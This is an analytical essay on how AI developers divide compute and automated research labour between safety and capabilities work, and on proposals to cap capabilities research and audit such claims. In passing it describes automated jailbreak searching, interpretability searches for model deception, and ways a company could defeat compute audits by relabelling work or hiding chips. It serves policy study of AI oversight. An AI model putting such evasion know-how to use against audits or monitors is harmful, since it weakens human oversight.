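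A lot of safety research can also be scored, as Chen and colleagues showed with ten failures that developers want to fix. They chose these failures partly in response to Bowkis and colleagues' warning, so that they could use a benchmark, rather than a person's impression, to determine whether a fix had worked. Someone still has to decide first whether the benchmark measures the right thing, but one good decision can then support hundreds of experiments, which is a much better use of an expert's time than reading hundreds of papers.

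Checking a method can also be easier than inventing one. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. They expect verification to get harder as agents find stranger solutions, and suggest training agents to keep their work legible. Kirgis's agents had AI reviewers that spotted many of the faults human graders later raised, which gives some further support. But both of the papers they reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. The same reviewers would need to be tested on good papers to show whether they can tell good work from bad.

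The most ambitious reply is that progress on checkable problems will make the other problems checkable. Carlsmith hopes that automated empirical research could help with conceptual research. Anthropic says it chose to work on weak-to-strong supervision because a method that lets a weak supervisor train a stronger model well could help people train agents on fuzzy tasks that they judge poorly. Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful, because someone would have to grade the fuzzy tasks to know whether an agent's skill had carried over from easy ones, and grading them was the original difficulty. Methods also don't always carry over even between tasks that researchers can grade, as shown by the coding result of 0.47 and the half-point result on Sonnet 4.

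### Where more AI labour would help now

Correcting known failures is the clearest case of safety work that can be automated. Agents can already do most of it, and it needs little human attention once good benchmarks exist. Searching for jailbreaks is similar because it is usually easy to see whether a model gave harmful help. Anthropic has built a system called Anvil in which Claude looks for jailbreaks in the company's models and designs better safeguards (Skye and Eam, 2026, *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*).

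Skye and Eam ran a small trial outside the large developers. They gave GPT-6.1 Sol 12 hours and one graphics card to restore safe behaviour in a version of Google's small Gemma 4 model whose tendency to refuse had been removed. The agent could test its work repeatedly on 338 questions, and was tested on another 337 only after it had committed to a final version. Both sets came from the same two benchmarks, so the second set could show whether questions had been memorised, but not whether the fix worked only on those benchmarks. Skye and Eam also wanted to know whether tasks like this could be used to train agents in safety research, which would make each well-designed benchmark useful for both evaluation and training.

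Agents can also take over the engineering in projects that people lead. Kirgis's agents could run experiments, repeat them on other models and write code to reproduce every result. A researcher who already knows which experiment would settle a question could use a lot of that labour, but the models in these tests are unlikely to work out which question to ask.

Some safety research could use much more computing power as well as more agents. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour on one chip. But some failures may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days, and a researcher might need many such runs to observe one reliably. Chen and colleagues worry that this will make alignment fall behind capabilities. A larger safety share would let researchers gather evidence that they couldn't get with a small budget.

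Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck is now designing benchmarks for failures that nobody has measured yet. Agents can write the test questions and the code, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that a flaw in a metric affects every later result that relies on it, so people should probably keep the final say on benchmarks for now. They should probably also keep the final say on which research directions to pursue and whether the evidence as a whole shows that a model is safe to deploy. A developer that wants more of this work done would do better to move experienced researchers to it, as Anthropic has begun to do during its training delay, than to give the existing team another thousand agents.

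## Proposed limits on the division and how they would be checked

Anthropic chose to move researchers to safety during its training delay, and it can move them back at any time. Others have proposed limits that would be harder for a developer to drop. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

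A third is more than five times the 6% of R&D compute that Anthropic estimated for July 2026, but the third is a share of budget, not compute. Budgets include salaries, and safety research needs more people and fewer chips than capabilities research, so safety's share of the money is probably higher than its share of compute. "Ethical use" is also broad enough that a company could count studies of bias or rules about offensive content towards the third, much as OpenAI widened its 2023 pledge from superintelligence alignment to all of its safety efforts.

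The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes incentives that apply once a company crosses a risk threshold, rather than a permanent split between safety and capabilities. Its 2026 report responds to an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to "pace" automated AI research, meaning to slow it deliberately. Policymakers would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and at what threshold. A company that crossed the threshold would get incentives to move chips and staff from those activities to serving customers, building applications, or doing research that makes further automation safer. That research would include alignment and work on society's resilience, such as defences against engineered viruses.

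A threshold requires nothing of companies if the danger never arrives, and IFP hopes that people who disagree about how fast AI will improve could still agree on one in advance. But IFP leaves the thresholds to later analysis and doesn't say how much research capacity a company would have to move to safety. If a threshold takes effect late, most of the benefit of early safety research in Gan's model is also lost.

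### Minimums and ceilings

Bengio and colleagues proposed a minimum for safety. A rule could instead set a maximum for capabilities research, or set both. Dean and Larsen, who write for the AI Futures Project, give an example of a developer that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities R&D and 4% on other R&D, meaning research with minimal effects on capabilities. The table applies several rules to that developer to show how they differ.

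| Division of all compute | Capabilities R&D | Other R&D | Customers, safeguards and idle chips | Other R&D as a share of all R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and Larsen's starting example | 64% | 4% | 32% | 6% |
| A third of R&D compute must go to safety | 45% | 23% | 32% | 33% |
| Capabilities capped at 15%, customers get the rest | 15% | 4% | 81% | 21% |
| Dean and Larsen's paced example | 19% | 11% | 70% | 37% |
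| At least 70% for customers and 25% for safety | 5% | 25% | 70% | 83% |

The one-third minimum gives safety research almost six times as much compute but barely restrains capabilities research. If the company's compute doubles every six months, as Anthropic's spending recently did, capabilities research has as much compute after three months as it started with. The company's models are then advancing as fast as before, even though it has followed the rule throughout.

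By the same calculation, the 15% ceiling restrains capabilities research for about a year, but safety research gets no extra compute if the company uses all the freed chips to serve customers. Safety's share of R&D still rises from 6% to 21%, because total R&D has shrunk. A company could reach the one-third share that Bengio and colleagues propose without giving safety any more chips, by cutting capabilities R&D to 8% of its compute.

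In Dean and Larsen's paced example, capabilities R&D's share of chips falls by 45 percentage points. Of those, 32 go to customers, and about 7 each go to safeguard classifiers and other R&D. Although the plan was written by people worried about AI takeover, it gives most of the freed chips to paying customers, which should make it easier for companies to accept.

The last row comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. The proposal sets minimum shares for customers and for safety research, which limits capabilities to whatever remains. A 100% minimum for customers would amount to a pause on training.

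A ceiling on capabilities research may add little to a minimum for safety research if the safety research happens early enough. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, early safety research that takes compute only from customers comes within one percentage point of the best tested rule that also cuts capabilities research. However, that comparison caps customers' loss of services at 11.5% and assumes the regulator can tell safety research from capabilities research.

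### From chip logs to a published percentage

OpenAI never said how anyone would check its pledge of a fifth of its compute. Dean and Larsen propose checking such claims through a procedure they call "verified compute allocation disclosures".

First, the company logs every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log records its owner, the type of chip, the hours used, and the code and data. It also records which agent started the job and which jobs and agents the job started. Suppose an agent writes a new training algorithm and launches 40 test runs. Because the log links the agent to the runs, an auditor can count both the runs and the agent's own chip time as capabilities research. Without that link, the agent's time would look like ordinary internal use of a model.

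For models that serve customers, the log records whether the company later trains on the output. Two percent of compute in the starting example falls into this group, and Dean and Larsen add it to the 64% for a capabilities total of 66%. Their paced example comes to 20% on the same basis, so even that would exceed a 15% cap. Some customers have agreements under which the company keeps no record of their conversations, so the log has no transcript and an auditor has less evidence.

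Next, the company sorts the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, using AI to classify most of them and people to check the results. It also estimates how many chips were idle as spares, during breakdowns or in new racks not yet in use.

It then weights the hours by chip quality. This correction would have mattered for OpenAI's Superalignment team, which reportedly worked on the company's oldest hardware.

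The company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its conversion rates between chips, and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of around 30 projects it classified as something other than capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

This last requirement looks surprisingly strong for something that takes so little effort. If a tenth of the compute in that category went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If only 2% was mislabelled, one sample would include such a project about 45% of the time, but six samples over twelve weeks would include at least one about 97% of the time. Someone would still have to recognise the project as mislabelled from the company's own description of it.

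### What the auditor has to find

An outside auditor then checks the disclosure. Lifland divides this into two tasks, confirming that the compute the auditor can see goes where the company says and confirming that no compute is hidden. Because a company could run forbidden experiments on undeclared chips or buy the work from another firm, Lifland wants auditors to verify how many chips the company has as well as what it does with them.

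Lifland argues that almost every other way of slowing AI development needs the same checks. For example, a rule that a company must wait 90 days before using a new model for research is useless if the company can run the model in an undeclared data centre. He describes his confidence in these arguments as medium.

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure is strong enough to verify a slowdown, because a company that stands to lose a race has a powerful incentive to defeat it. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even when a company is under significant pressure to defeat the procedure.

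If that means 6% of all compute, a company under a 15% cap could use 21% for capabilities research. On Gan's square-root assumption, its research would go about 18% faster than the cap allows. That error is tolerable in a rule meant to cut capabilities research from 64%, but it is larger than the entire 4% that goes to other R&D in the starting example. An audit with this margin of error could therefore enforce a tight cap on capabilities research without being able to show whether a small safety budget had doubled or disappeared.

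People disagree about how much has to be built before such limits can start. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require companies to slow down with essentially no preparation, although preparation would help. It thinks that if penalties were harsh enough, employee interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify how a company uses its compute, though it would prefer auditors with the access of a privileged employee. IFP puts more weight on technology, and wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to lead a consortium with industry that would test verification tools and arrange the construction of a fully verifiable data centre.

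These proposals partly address different problems. A few dozen auditors with good access could probably catch an American company that moved a tenth of its chips to the wrong projects, because hundreds of employees would know. The same method would be much less effective between countries that don't trust each other's auditors or protect each other's whistleblowers.

### What a 15% cap would buy

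Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves very quickly, by one year. This estimate depends on the cap starting in January 2027, which is only weeks away, and on companies obeying it.

The size of the estimate is at least plausible. If compute doubles every six months, a company that cut capabilities research from 64% to 15% would need about a year of growth to restore the compute that research had before. The delay to capabilities would be shorter, since research continues in the meantime. In Gan's model, the same cut extends an 18-month period to about 27 months, a nine-month delay. Neither calculation accounts for researchers using their remaining chips more efficiently, which would shorten the delay further.

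Dean and Larsen say that a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should spend it setting up a more durable policy.

A constant cap also adds most of its delay too early, as the AI Futures Project admits. If the early part of the dangerous period would take ten months at full speed and the last part one month, a cap that halves the pace of both gives society ten extra months with the weaker systems and only one with the strongest. Extra time is worth more at the end, when the systems are more dangerous and could do more of the safety research.

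One remedy is to tighten the cap as models improve. Lifland distinguishes unconditional rules, such as a 10% cap throughout, from conditional ones that apply only when a risk assessment or capability test triggers them. A conditional rule can put the delay where it is most useful, but whoever carries out the assessment will be under pressure from the company. The AI Futures Project's first choice is a direct limit on risk, with independent assessors estimating the danger each company poses. It worries that companies would sway the assessors and that a hostile government could use their subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked. A limit on the share of compute is cruder, but it is the same for every company.

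A cap on research compute has two advantages over delaying individual training runs. While a run is delayed, researchers keep finding better methods. These build up into what Lifland calls a software overhang, which can cause a sudden jump in capabilities when the run starts, and rivals might steal the methods before then. A cap slows the discovery of those methods. It also covers every model, so researchers couldn't move their chips to other models, as they did at OpenAI in August.

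### Drawing the line around capabilities

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means. He writes that it is much easier to call for pacing than to defend any one of the flawed ways of doing it. For a compute rule, the main difficulty is deciding which jobs count as capabilities research.

Westover and Sheffield have three requirements for a definition. First, limiting the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress. Second, the limit should still do so when companies rearrange or redescribe their work to get around the definition. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

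Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities research would meet all three requirements. Westover and Sheffield want a narrower definition because companies should be able to use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because letting outsiders use the models spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. They therefore make exceptions, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", but would drop one or both if these prove too hard to judge.

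The proposed definition is deliberately broad, so it will catch some harmless work. It also excludes activities that use very little compute, treating them as negligible. This saves auditors from arguing about thousands of small jobs, but the rule doesn't cover a researcher with a brilliant idea and a few chips.

Dean and Larsen are similarly strict about work that advances both safety and capabilities. They don't think the exact boundary matters much, as long as companies can't use exempt compute in ways that greatly advance capabilities.

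It helps to see how these principles would apply to some ordinary safety projects.

**Training a model to follow instructions** makes it more obedient and also more useful, as the history of human feedback training showed. It counts as capabilities work under Dean and Larsen's rule, and Westover and Sheffield's preference for caution supports the same classification. A small experiment on whether a model still obeys its developer when a user tries to trick it might qualify as a narrow safety activity, but the full training of a flagship model would not. Under a tight cap, a company would therefore have to take the chips for this training from the same allowance as its pretraining runs, and might do less of it. This is a drawback of the strict definition, though customers' demand for obedient models would limit the reduction.

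An interpretability team that searches an existing model for signs of deception has a good claim to an exemption, because the project uses modest compute and its result doesn't directly make the next model stronger. But if the team uses the same software to find out which training examples teach a model mathematics, and the company changes its training data accordingly, that work is capabilities research. An auditor who looked only at the team's name would misclassify it, so the log has to include the code and data for each job.

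**Building tests of dangerous abilities.** A company might write 500 automatically scored hacking tasks to find out whether a new model is dangerous. Running the test is safety work. But the company could also use the same tasks for reinforcement learning, which would make a model better at hacking. The task files would be identical in both cases, so the classification should depend on whether the company uses the tasks or the model's answers in training. The compute for any such training should count as capabilities research. It is harder to classify the work if a company trains five versions of a model, tests them all, and keeps the best, because the test helps it build a stronger model even though it never trains on the test.

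Anthropic's own counting rules also exclude work that advances both safety and capabilities from its safety figure, so a strict definition is workable at least for a rough estimate. A cap would make this definition much more burdensome for Anthropic, because at present classifying a project as capabilities only lowers the company's safety percentage.

### Relabelling and spillovers

Once a limit applies, a company can use any chips it reclassifies as safety research to stay ahead. Managers could ask researchers to describe the safety benefits of each project, approve the projects whose safety benefits happened to be commercially useful, and end up with a safety programme that was mostly product research. Dean and Larsen list misclassification among the attacks that most worry them, and note that it can happen without explicit deception.

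The AI Futures Project proposes checking only whether a company has published its research, instead of judging whether the research counts as safety. Under its August plan, companies would have to publish the results and, by default, the code of everything they ran on the compute reserved for safety. A company that used this compute to find a better training method would pay the whole cost and have to share the method with all of its competitors, so it would do better to use the compute for something else.

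Good safety research often needs the company's real models and methods. If all the code had to become public, researchers might work with outdated substitutes and learn less about the systems that matter. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow some exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers appeal to an auditor for further exceptions. It would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to tolerate even if it all went to capabilities research, and raise it towards 25% once the system worked. Companies could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety organisations.

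Publication also doesn't prevent spillovers, in which honest safety research advances capabilities, and it spreads them to every developer in the world. The AI Futures Project assumes that its 25% for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent directly on them. Gan's model with spillovers uses the same rate of one fifth.

At that rate, spillovers add less than one percentage point to the effective capabilities share of a company that spends 64% on capabilities and 4% on safety. Under the August plan, they double that share from 5% to 10%. If the true rate were a half, the share under the plan would be 17.5%, more than three times what the ceiling appears to allow. The effect of a stricter ceiling therefore depends more on what happens in the exempt research.

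As an alternative to publication, the AI Futures Project suggests that auditors estimate how much a company would gain by using the capabilities insights from its safety research in its best models. The government would then adjust the minimum. This would allow secret work on production systems, but auditors would have to judge an idea's value before anyone had tried it at full scale, and companies themselves often get this wrong.

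### Measuring the results

Even a perfect audit of the share of research capacity devoted to safety shows only what a company spent. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., March 2026) proposes 14 metrics and recommends that companies use three of them to compare the automation of safety research with that of capabilities research.

The simplest check is to test AI systems on both safety and capabilities research tasks and see where they improve faster. Most current tests cover software engineering, so someone would first have to write more tasks in fields such as interpretability. Tests also become useless when models get nearly everything right, and they leave out much of what makes real research hard.

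A more expensive method is to give the same tasks to people, to AI systems, and to people working with AI. The difference shows how much AI adds, but results depend heavily on who the people are, as the comparisons between Anthropic's agents and human researchers showed. The third metric is a regular survey of staff, which could cover whether AI increases the safety team's productivity as much as the pretraining team's. Surveys are cheap but have all the weaknesses of the one Anthropic gave to 16 of its employees. Still, people's errors may partly cancel out in a comparison between teams at the same company.

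These metrics would provide measured multipliers to replace the invented ones in the worked example at the start. A regulator could use them to calculate the safety share that keeps the old balance between safety and capabilities, whereas any number written into law now would be a guess.

Chan and colleagues also propose tracking how companies divide compute among research activities, mainly as a sign of automation, since using agents for research would shift compute towards running models internally. They suggest that governments collect this data confidentially and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. Outside groups can estimate part of the breakdown from public sources.

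OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, would rather limit the models themselves. He proposes that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. No company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One advantage over compute shares is that a company stuck at a limit would have a commercial reason to do the safety research needed to pass it, and no reason to use chips on research that wouldn't help.

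Unfortunately, loss misses a great deal. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan argues that a limit on loss would be easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Such a limit also requires an agreed test of whether a company understands its models well enough, the kind of fuzzy question on which safety researchers most often disagree.

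### What the law requires now

No law appears to require developers to disclose how they divide compute or AI labour between safety and capabilities, and they do not seem to have signed an agreement with each other to do so. Anthropic published its July estimate voluntarily and could decide not to publish another.

The nearest existing channel for compute disclosures is California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies first add the disclosures to this framework, then move them as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial reports or a dedicated regulation. A chief executive who could face legal trouble for reporting a false percentage would take more care to get it right, so Dean and Larsen expect companies would do much of the checking themselves.

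IFP asks Congress to require transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated research, require incident reports, and protect whistleblowers. It separately recommends that companies and industry bodies share information about trends in automation. A law that did what IFP asks might still let each company decide how much of its automated research capacity goes to safety.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out Amodei's proposed principles for legislation, which include testing and auditing, outside evaluators with employee-like access, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Evaluators with that access could verify a developer's division of compute with little extra effort. Anthropic already plans to let its embedded evaluators monitor figures such as its compute allocation, so it has less to fear from a legal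 duty than a competitor that has never calculated its allocation.

### Why companies might object

Developers would probably object first that the figures are trade secrets, but four or five broad percentages reveal little about methods, and the auditor can keep everything else confidential. Anthropic has already published a safety share with no obvious harm to its business. The logs are a more serious concern, because a complete record of a company's experiments would be very valuable to a thief. They should stay on the company's own systems, and auditors should inspect them there.

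A better objection is that a minimum share rewards waste. A team that finds a safety method needing a tenth of the chips makes it harder for the company to meet its quota. If Anthropic raised safety from 6% to a third of R&D compute while the total quadrupled in a year, its safety teams would have about 22 times as much compute. The experiments with automated researchers suggest that the company would run out of people who can design benchmarks and check results long before it ran out of chips. Some of the compute would go to repeating experiments unnecessarily.

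Letting companies donate the surplus to outside researchers would help, as would raising the minimum gradually. The objection is still mostly right, though, and is a reason to rely more on a ceiling. Under a ceiling, a company can give safety researchers all the chips they can use and sell the rest to customers, so it has no need to invent projects. But a ceiling also encourages efficiency in capabilities research, because a method that needs fewer chips lets a company advance further within the limit. Over several years, these efficiency gains could undo much of the slowdown, so the ceiling would have to fall.

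The hardest objection to answer is that some rivals may not adopt the limits. If only one company capped its capabilities research at 15%, a less careful one might take the lead. A US law could cover every American developer, but not Chinese ones.

The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to copy and worse methods to steal. IFP would gain more time by tightening controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them. Both replies have some force while China is behind, but they get weaker as the gap closes, because a company that has caught up no longer needs to copy anyone. The AI Futures Project accepts that the United States might have to relax its limits if China sped up.

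Verified disclosures are useful even to someone who finds this objection convincing. Some companies would slow down only if their rivals did. With audited figures, such a company could promise to keep capabilities research below 20% as long as its rivals did the same, and withdraw within weeks if one of them broke the agreement. Companies could start disclosing before anyone agreed to a limit, and they would give up very little by doing so.

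*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* disputes that competition from rivals is a decisive argument against restraint. It argues that automated alignment research would help, but that the time available for it still matters. If humanity survives some realistic cases only by slowing down, a policy of never slowing down amounts to a plan to die in those cases. This is a good reason to build the means of restraint in advance, but it doesn't establish that one country's cap would be enough. A cap that only changed which company reached the dangerous systems first would buy very little time.
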